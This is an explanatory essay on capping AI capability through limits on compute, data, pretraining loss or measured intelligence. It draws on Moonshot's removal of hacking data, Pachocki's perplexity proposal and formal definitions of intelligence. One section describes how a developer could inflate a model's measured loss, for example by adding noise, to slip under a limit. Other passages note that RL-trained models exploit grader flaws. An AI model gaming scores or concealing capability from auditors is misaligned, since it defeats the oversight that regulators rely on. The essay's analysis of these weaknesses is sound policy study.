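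In reinforcement learning (RL), a model trains on its own graded attempts. People still have to write the tasks and the grader, but one programming problem can yield thousands of different attempts. Microsoft AI designed its RL system to keep scores rising over many thousands of steps, roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of training. Each equal gain therefore takes more compute than the last, but it doesn't require more human writing.

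### AlphaGo Zero and the need for a perfect score

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, became superhuman at Go without training on any human games. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned partly from records of human play. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played random moves against itself. Before each move, a search program tried about 1,600 continuations, guided by a neural network's estimates of which moves were good and who was likely to win. The search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner, which made the next round of searches stronger.

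After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero used no human data, so a cap on that data would have made no difference to it, but a cap on compute would have meant fewer games.

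The method worked because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly. It can determine which moves are legal, how each one changes the board, and who has won at the end. Suppose the scoring program had a bug that gave White twenty extra points for some rare arrangement of stones. Human players might never notice. A system that plays millions of games and keeps whatever wins would find the arrangement and learn to build it, and more training would make it better at exploiting the bug and worse at Go.

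Few tasks have such a reliable score. Mathematics comes close, because a program can check every step of a formal proof. Tests for software are a little less reliable, since code can pass them all and still be wrong. A business plan has no exact score, and a model that grades one may give high marks to confident writing. In biology there is often an exact answer, but finding it takes months of laboratory work. So a limit on human data would slow progress least in mathematics and programming, and programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

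### Turning compute into data

Generating data takes compute. Running a network with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, so G operations produce about G/(2N) tokens. With 10^24 operations, a network of 100 billion parameters can generate about 5 trillion tokens. If a grader accepts one token in ten, about 500 billion remain.

If a law caps human text at D₀, the developer can still train on a total of

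D = D₀ + pG/2N

where p is the share of generated text that passes the grader. The law fixes the first term, but the second grows with the developer's compute and with the quality of its models, which raises p. To hold D down, the regulator would have to cap G as well. A data cap that works is therefore partly a compute cap in disguise.

The regulator could close this gap by counting every training token, whether a person or a model wrote it. But training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so for a network of a given size, a limit on tokens is equivalent to a limit on compute. Better algorithms would weaken both in the same way.

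The formula counts a generated token as equal to a human one, which is generous to developers. Generated tokens may be more useful than human ones for learning to prove theorems, because the grader has checked them, but they can be useless for learning facts. If a collection of text never mentions a certain town, no amount of computation on that text will reveal who its mayor is. Somebody has to supply the fact, or the system has to find it elsewhere. This gives a regulator some hope of withholding particular subjects.

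### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot tried to withhold hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro by limiting its training data. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it, and the company cannot recall it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not want to release weights that extended the frontier of hacking ability. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the amount of later training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning stage. For the public release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

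Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives these results.

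| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Later training had added 57 percentage points to K3's score, and removing the hacking material took back 9.5 of them, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the gain. That is a poor result for anyone hoping to hold a dangerous skill at its old level, though the removal had a little more effect than the drop in score suggests. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and scores near the top of a test tend to understate differences. The removal also met Moonshot's own modest aim, since the company says the released model is still behind the best closed ones.

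K3.1 Pro was made by training K3 further, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The experiment is therefore not a clean test of removing a subject from the training data. A developer who filtered the text from the start might have held capability down more.

### Why facts are easier to withhold than skills

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data from the beginning. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program flagged documents with two or more suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small model checked some of them again, and the researchers kept those it judged harmless.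 The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

On a version of the test that had the model judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The ignorance was also hard to undo. When they trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, the models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. That attack took two chips about 17 hours, so a determined group could train them for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting enough good text would be harder, because the dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make.

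The protection disappeared when the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, and the models answered well. They could use facts they had not learned in training, so a filtered model with a search engine might be nearly as dangerous as an unfiltered one if the information is easy to find online. The models were also small and weak, and filtering might protect less in a model that can work out missing facts from related ones. The tests used multiple-choice questions instead of practical tasks.

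Moonshot's hacking test gave the model the source code and a hint, which together contained most of the facts it needed. The model had to supply the skill of reading unfamiliar code, working out what happens in memory, forming a plan and trying again when it failed. Every ordinary debugging task teaches some of that skill. The two results are consistent because O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge that a model can get only from a small set of documents, whereas Moonshot tried to remove a skill that the model could build from everything else it had learned.

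O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between precise knowledge and general tendencies. They note that filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models safer, and suspect that a tendency to be toxic doesn't depend on any particular documents. The same reasoning applies more strongly to intelligence. A list of the mutations that help a virus spread through the air may appear in a few dozen papers, and a model can't deduce it from the rest of biology. Careful reasoning, by contrast, appears in legal judgments, chess commentary, physics homework and everyday arguments, so a regulator who wanted to filter it out would have to remove most of the useful text.

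Hacking is also hard to withhold because a computer can check in seconds whether an exploit works. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro and has enough chips could put the security tasks back and let the model relearn by trial and error. This is not possible in the same way for a virus, because somebody has to grow it. Filtering is therefore most useful where the facts are rare and experiments are slow, and least useful for skills a model can learn through automated trial and error.

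## Whether a limit on pretraining loss catches every input

A developer under a compute cap can still look for better text and better methods, and one under a data cap can generate more data. Jakub Pachocki proposes limiting pretraining loss instead of the inputs to pretraining. More compute, better text and more efficient methods all tend to lower this loss, so a developer who found a better algorithm would have to train with less compute to stay within the limit. But pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning (RL) or long reasoning. By one estimate, open-weight models at a fixed pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the open-weight frontier.

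### What the number measures

Suppose a test passage has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, 1.15, is the loss, and the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.16. This is the same loss as spreading probability evenly over 3.16 options for every token. Half of the total comes from the token given a probability of 0.1, so better predictions on the hard parts of a text can lower the loss a lot.

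Pachocki calls such a model a compressor. A program can use the model's predictions to store a token with a probability of one half in one bit and a token with a probability of one quarter in two bits, so better predictions make the files smaller. The usual explanation for why better prediction produces intelligence is that some tokens are hard to predict without understanding. For example, a model can better predict the number at the end of a worked calculation if it can do the calculation.

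To test how closely loss and ability are related, Du et al. (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and gave them tasks from 12 datasets. Loss predicted the scores regardless of model size or the amount of text, so a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for longer should do about equally well if their losses match. This is good evidence for treating size and training as one quantity. But all the models used the same text source, architecture and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and developers change these from one generation to the next.

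### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's test set is a sample of its own source code that it keeps out of training. The company has tracked the score privately since at least 2019 and has measured it on internal code since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The table gives Pachocki's approximate figures and the perplexities calculated from them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

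| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

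KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) recounts from the essay that, soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining itself is possible as soon as 2027. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and suspects that nobody is testing for them yet.

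He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it. His example is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, and each would hold until developers met its safety conditions.

The news that week made the proposal look urgent. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, sees the proposal as partly a response to Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician there had produced with an unreleased model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also estimated that AI research at Anthropic had doubled in speed by October, though it thought the research could be moving anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before.

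*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to the top of Pachocki's window in less than five months. At the earlier rate, it would take about two years and nine months.

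The recent rate of progress may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that much of the recent speed-up is catch-up, with old ideas and spare compute finally going into finished models. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw treats catch-up as the default explanation but does not claim it is certain. A catch-up would end by itself, whereas an acceleration caused by AI doing the research might not, so which one is happening matters a great deal for deciding how soon a limit is needed.

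Pachocki names four weaknesses of his measure. Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, and a score does not measure what a model can do. The measure also leaves out every advance made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

### A compute cap that falls by itself

With a loss limit, regulators would not have to guess how fast algorithms are improving, as they do when they lower a compute cap to hold capability constant.

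If a developer divides its compute between model size and text in the best way, the scaling law for pretraining simplifies to

L = E + k/(C × M)^γ

where E is the floor, k is a constant, C is training compute and M is algorithmic efficiency. The exponent γ is αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.18 with the corrected constants for Chinchilla. Keeping L above a limit L₀ is the same as keeping C × M below (k/(L₀ − E))^(1/γ). If M triples, the amount of compute that a developer may legally use falls to a third. Nobody has to measure M or hold a meeting to revise the rule. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes makes much the same point. He thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because greater efficiency seems to explain much of the recent acceleration.

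The formula accounts less well for better data, which lowers the measured loss only if it helps the model predict the test text. A developer who added thousands of good chemistry textbooks to the training mix might get a model that is much better at chemistry but see almost no change in its loss on source code. Patel and Han ran into this problem when they compared text collections from different years. Each model had learned from different text, so they could not rank the models fairly by loss on one fixed set and used ten benchmarks instead.

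Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to tell how much progress a given limit allows. Suppose developers agree to let loss fall from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks from 0.26 to 0.20. With the exponent γ at 0.18, that takes about 4 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.65, the avoidable part shrinks from 0.11 to 0.05, which takes about 80 times as much. The exponent comes from experiments on web text, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

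Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart. In hindsight, new mathematics appeared at a loss of about 0.76, but someone choosing a limit in 2023 to prevent it would have been guessing. So would anyone who picks 0.72 today to prevent an automated AI researcher. This is a good reason to set the first limit close to the present level, where people at least know what the models can do.

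A loss limit also does little to help inspectors find violators. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but only somebody who can run a model on the test text can measure its loss. The limit works for companies that submit to it. As algorithms improve, developers could use smaller and smaller machines to train a model that breaks the limit, as they could with a falling compute cap.

### GPT-4.5 and o3

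Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it as a limit is that it does not measure the gains from RL. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which summarises results on many tests in a single number. The table gives the figures, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them alongside those for three Claude models.

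| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The OpenAI models' losses come from OpenAI's test, so they can't be compared with the Sonnet losses, which Anthropic measured on its own code. Within each company, though, scores rose with hardly any change in loss. The three Sonnet models gained 10 points, and o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5, which had a much better pretraining result, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o.

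A limit at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two, which is a poor result for a rule meant to restrain intelligence. The limit is still partly defensible, because GPT-4.5 did not get the long-reasoning training that made o3 strong. If OpenAI had given it that training, it would probably have overtaken o3. A low loss may be better evidence of what a developer could make from a model than of what the model can do when it is measured, and a cautious regulator has reason to care about both.

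Nobody knows how much potential remains in models that already exist. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses despite being almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that, on three of four measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's pretraining loss, they could still have made most of these gains.

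The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and RL works best. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Abilities that are hard to grade automatically may depend more on pretraining. If so, a loss limit would restrict them more. These abilities probably include some that matter for safety, such as judging which research ideas are worth pursuing.

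In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell much faster than before while two capability indices stayed on trend, the reverse of the earlier divergence between the two kinds of measurement. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that differences in how well models use additional output tokens might explain the gap. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) says this is only a hypothesis, from a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Anthropic's newest results fit Pachocki's view better. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had both a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than the company's best released model, Fable 5.2.

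### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

These comparisons cover a few models from two companies. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives a broader estimate, based on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. It includes every reasoning model that had an available base model (the version produced by pretraining) and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on Ivanov's machine.

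Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than anything the models had seen in training. He then fitted a linear equation:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient b measures how a finished model's score varies with its base model's loss, and c measures how much scores rise each year when base-model loss is held constant. So a loss limit would not restrict the improvement measured by c, which includes gains from better RL and greater use of inference compute. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

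Ivanov found that c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Simple changes to the method barely affected the estimate. More drastic ones, such as using only models from one laboratory, could affect it more, but 52% always stayed within the new error bars.

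On Epoch AI's scale, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Gaining 20 points takes about a year and a half at 13.3 points a year, and about two years and eleven months at 6.9. If Ivanov's result carried over to the leading companies, a loss limit would add almost a year and a half to each 20-point gain, but capability would keep rising. Ivanov concludes that the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. He does not think this makes it a bad proposal, because half speed is better than full speed and might be the right amount of slowing.

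Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over, and progress under a limit could be faster or slower than he found. The developers of the models he studied were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would move the same people and chips to later training, which could then improve faster than 6.9 points a year. But open-weight developers can train their models on the outputs of stronger closed ones, and part of the gain at fixed loss may come from that. If the limit applied to everyone, there would be fewer stronger models to copy. RL might also run out of abilities to draw out of a base model that never improves. His data cannot show which effect is larger, because no developer in the sample was working under a limit.

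### Tokenizers and private test sets

A common limit needs a score that is comparable across companies, and loss per token is not, because companies split text into tokens differently. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the loss per token and makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

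Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, and the negative log probabilities sum to 760 for each model. One model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the file | 760 | 760 |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Loss per byte | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would allow the first model and forbid the second, although they predict equally well. The second developer could comply just by switching to longer tokens. If it cut the file into only 900 tokens, the model's loss per token would rise to 0.84 without any change in how well the model predicts the file.

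Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the distortion, since the file has the same number of bytes with any tokenizer. Ivanov made a similar adjustment before comparing models. Several people at OpenAI quickly told Manheim that the essay was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers would not be hard. They are right about the adjustment, but his complaint was partly about fairness. He thinks a company that sincerely wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting.

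Loss per byte still depends on which code the company tests, because some codebases are more repetitive and predictable than others. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so a model that scores 0.19 at one company could be much better than a model that scores 0.19 at the other. Kaplan says outsiders can compare how steeply the two companies' curves fall, but not the loss values themselves.

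The obvious remedy is a shared test set, which Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make fairly easily. It would have to stay secret, because a model trained on the test text would have a misleadingly low loss on it. Someone every company trusts would have to keep the text and either run the models on it or run the test inside each company. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, which would make this easier.

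The choice of text may also affect the shape of OpenAI's curve. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent models train on more code than older ones did, so a test on code could exaggerate the general improvement in pretraining. He also worries that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If nobody corrected for the change, and the new tokenizer cuts code into fewer tokens, later models would look worse than they are, and part of the long flat stretch would be an artefact of the change.

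Ivanov has some evidence on Ord's point about code. He calculated loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using three datasets for each. The three results correlated strongly, and his estimate hardly changed with the choice of text, which makes it less likely that code badly distorts the picture in general. His results can't confirm OpenAI's sudden acceleration in 2026, because his sample included none of OpenAI's frontier models. OpenAI could test that directly by publishing the same models' losses per byte on ordinary prose.

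### Making the score worse on purpose

A developer near a loss limit would want its model to look worse, which is easier than making it look better, as people usually do when they cheat on tests. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity is infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable.

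An auditor would notice the missing Z but might miss a subtler trick. Suppose a developer mixes noise into a model's predictions, so that 10% of the probability always goes to nonsense tokens. Every correct token then gets nine-tenths of its former probability, and the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would score about 0.865, only a little better than GPT-4.5. The developer could restore the original predictions by removing the noise before using the model.

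Kaplan's second objection, as summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that developers could evade the limit with almost no effort by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Zach Stein-Perlman raises the same objection in a reply to Manheim. Manheim agrees that deliberately making the loss worse is trivial, but thinks loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures.

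Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, then briefly train the model themselves to bring out any ability the company had hidden. That should work against added noise, because brief ordinary training would teach the model to stop assigning probability to nonsense. They are more worried about cases where nobody can tell whether a company is cheating. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once or filling in gaps in a passage, or it might train on unusual data that makes ordinary text harder to predict. Each of these could be a sincere attempt to build a better model, and each would make the old score less meaningful. The researchers expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and to improve the standard over time.

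The ambiguity is more serious for a permanent ceiling than for a pause of a few months. Companies will mostly keep training models the way they do now over a few months, but within ten years somebody may well find a way to build capable systems without predicting text. Such a system would have no pretraining loss to limit.

### More reinforcement learning and unused algorithms

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards RL, which "may be a more dangerous path". An RL environment is a set of tasks with a grader, and a model that learns to exploit a flaw in the grader may do the same in other settings. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

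The limit omits later training, which Larsen and colleagues treat as a reason to add rules rather than reject the limit. That is fair, since a rule can be incomplete and still useful. Kaplan's objection is stronger, because an incomplete rule could leave people worse off if it moved effort from a safer kind of training to a riskier one. But he has no measurement of how much effort would move, and companies are already expanding RL without any limit. The best response to his objection is to limit RL at the same time. Kaplan himself would track several measures, including loss.

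Companies could also keep developing better pretraining methods without using them. Lorica mentions this as a drawback, and Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a limit holds loss at 0.70 for two years, a developer could train with nine times as much effective compute on the same chips the day the limit ended. Assuming a floor of 0.50 and the exponent used earlier, its loss would drop to about 0.64 in one run. The loss would pass through the range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities, with no time to study them as they appeared. Someone could also steal the unused methods and train a better model while everyone else kept to the limit.

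Other ways of slowing down create overhangs too. If companies move compute from research to customers, they can move it back, and if they wait before using a new model for research, they will have a stronger model ready when the wait ends. A loss limit creates a slightly smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities would, because later stages of training continue in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the later rush does more harm than the delay did good. They would much prefer a limit that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms, though that would bring back the difficulty of deciding which research counts.

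Overall, they think the proposal would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing. They considered a simple version in which companies agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They want an independent party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's essay does not provide for. Stein-Perlman is more critical and thinks limiting which models people may create is a fundamentally bad way to slow AI. He would rather cap the share of compute that goes into AI research or require companies to wait before deploying new models.

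They are probably right that limits on research compute would slow AI more over the next year or two, because those limits also slow RL and the search for algorithms. But an enforced loss limit is better for setting a ceiling, because it keeps a specified level of pretraining out of reach however long a company waits and however good its methods become. A company under a cap on research compute can still reach any level if it waits long enough. A loss limit also lets a developer stop before it has built the finished system, since it can forecast the loss before starting a large run and measure it before RL begins. However, the ceiling applies only to pretraining. Overall capability can keep growing under a loss limit, and Ivanov estimates that it would grow at least half as fast as it does now.

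## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can be capped

Limits on compute, data and pretraining loss all leave some way for capability to keep rising. A government could instead limit the intelligence measured in finished systems, regardless of how developers produced it. It would then need a way to rank any two systems by intelligence. Researchers have tried to define intelligence mathematically and to fit a single score to the results of many tests. Either approach can rank systems, but only after someone has decided which tasks count and how much.

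### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most ambitious definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They say that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers those actions with observations and a numerical reward, such as a maze or a game of chess. An agent π has the score

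Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many.

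An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576. An agent therefore raises its score slightly more by collecting 0.001 more reward in the simpler environment than by going from complete failure to complete success in the more complex one.

The score has a maximum because the weights add up to no more than 1 and no environment gives a total reward above 1. The best possible agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Intelligence under this definition therefore has a natural ceiling, but that ceiling is the limit of what any agent could do, which is far too high to help a regulator.

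Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings of bits in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a billion bits, meaning that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print it. This is a contradiction, because the program that printed it would be far shorter than a billion bits. An inspector could still estimate the score by testing an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments, though Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test this way is not straightforward.

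The definition also gives low scores to specialists. IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would do very badly, because chess is one fairly complex environment among countless simpler ones that Deep Blue cannot handle. Legg and Hutter think this is right, since they want to measure generality. But it would be a serious gap in a safety rule, because a system that was superb at designing pathogens and useless at everything else would fall far below any limit a government was likely to set.

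### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language, or formally on the "reference machine" that runs the program. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. But if the translator takes 20 bits, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that this could change how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

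Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be. They describe a world in which an agent's first action determines whether it gets full reward forever or none at all. On a suitably designed reference machine, the program for this world is so short that the world carries 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that chooses the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. If AIXI chooses wrongly, it is among the least intelligent agents possible by this measure. Another choice of machine can bring even an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the maximum score.

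These machines are contrived, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective" and report that an attempt to identify natural machines by how briefly they can simulate one another failed. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't help much either, because somebody has to choose the standard. A rule could still be written, since an international body could agree on a machine, as one once agreed on the length of the metre. But if two countries picked different machines, they could disagree about which systems were legal without either being mistaken.

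Even with an uncontroversial machine, the weights fit a regulator's concerns poorly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determines nearly the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A power grid or a parliament would take an enormously long program to describe, so a system's ability to take over either would hardly affect its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

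Dropping the weights does not solve the problem, because one agent could then outrank another only by doing at least as well in every environment. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent outranks any other in this way across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first choose differently, some environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. A useful ranking therefore needs either weights or a smaller set of environments.

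### What the no free lunch theorems rule out

Some critics have argued that general intelligence is impossible because of the no free lunch theorems, which computer scientists proved in the 1990s. One of them concerns a learner that has seen some examples and must predict the answers to new yes-or-no questions. If there are three new questions and all eight patterns of answers are equally likely, any method of prediction, including flipping a coin, will get 1.5 right on average.

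The no free lunch theorem treats all patterns as equally likely, which makes the examples a learner has seen useless as evidence about new ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the real world is very different. The chance that any program could shorten a long random string of bits by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million, whereas real data usually compress a great deal. The researchers also took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, rearranged them as images, and trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks still learned to predict well, although the tables had no visual structure. One learner can evidently exploit regularities that very different subjects share.

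The theorems show that one learner can outrank another on average only relative to some choice of problems, so a legal ceiling would have to state that choice. They do not show that all AI systems are equally intelligent in this world, or that no system could be better than another at nearly everything people care about. The theorems do not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because it gives simple environments more weight.

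### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Legg and Hutter score what an agent achieves. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this confuses intelligence with skill, which developers can increase by adding practice data. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes a program that stores a good action for every situation it has seen. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game while hardly generalising. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 system, Five, on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it.

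Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for built-in knowledge, practice and how far the tasks differ from what the system has met before. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. By Chollet's definition, the quicker learner is more intelligent, even though a test of skill would rank them equal.

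The two definitions overlap, because an agent that learns quickly will usually collect more reward. They differ on systems that succeed by brute force. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of answers. They add that a rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

A ceiling meant to prevent harm should follow Legg and Hutter's view on this point. A slow learner with a huge data centre can become as good at hacking as a quick one, and the harm to its victims does not depend on how much practice it needed. Yet an inspector would also want to know how fast a system learns, because a quick learner could pick up a dangerous skill after passing its inspection. The inspector would therefore have to measure both skill and learning speed, and a system could be high on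 one and low on the other.

Chollet designed the ARC benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that even on this benchmark, systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure only skill at one kind of puzzle. It notes that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark's second version.

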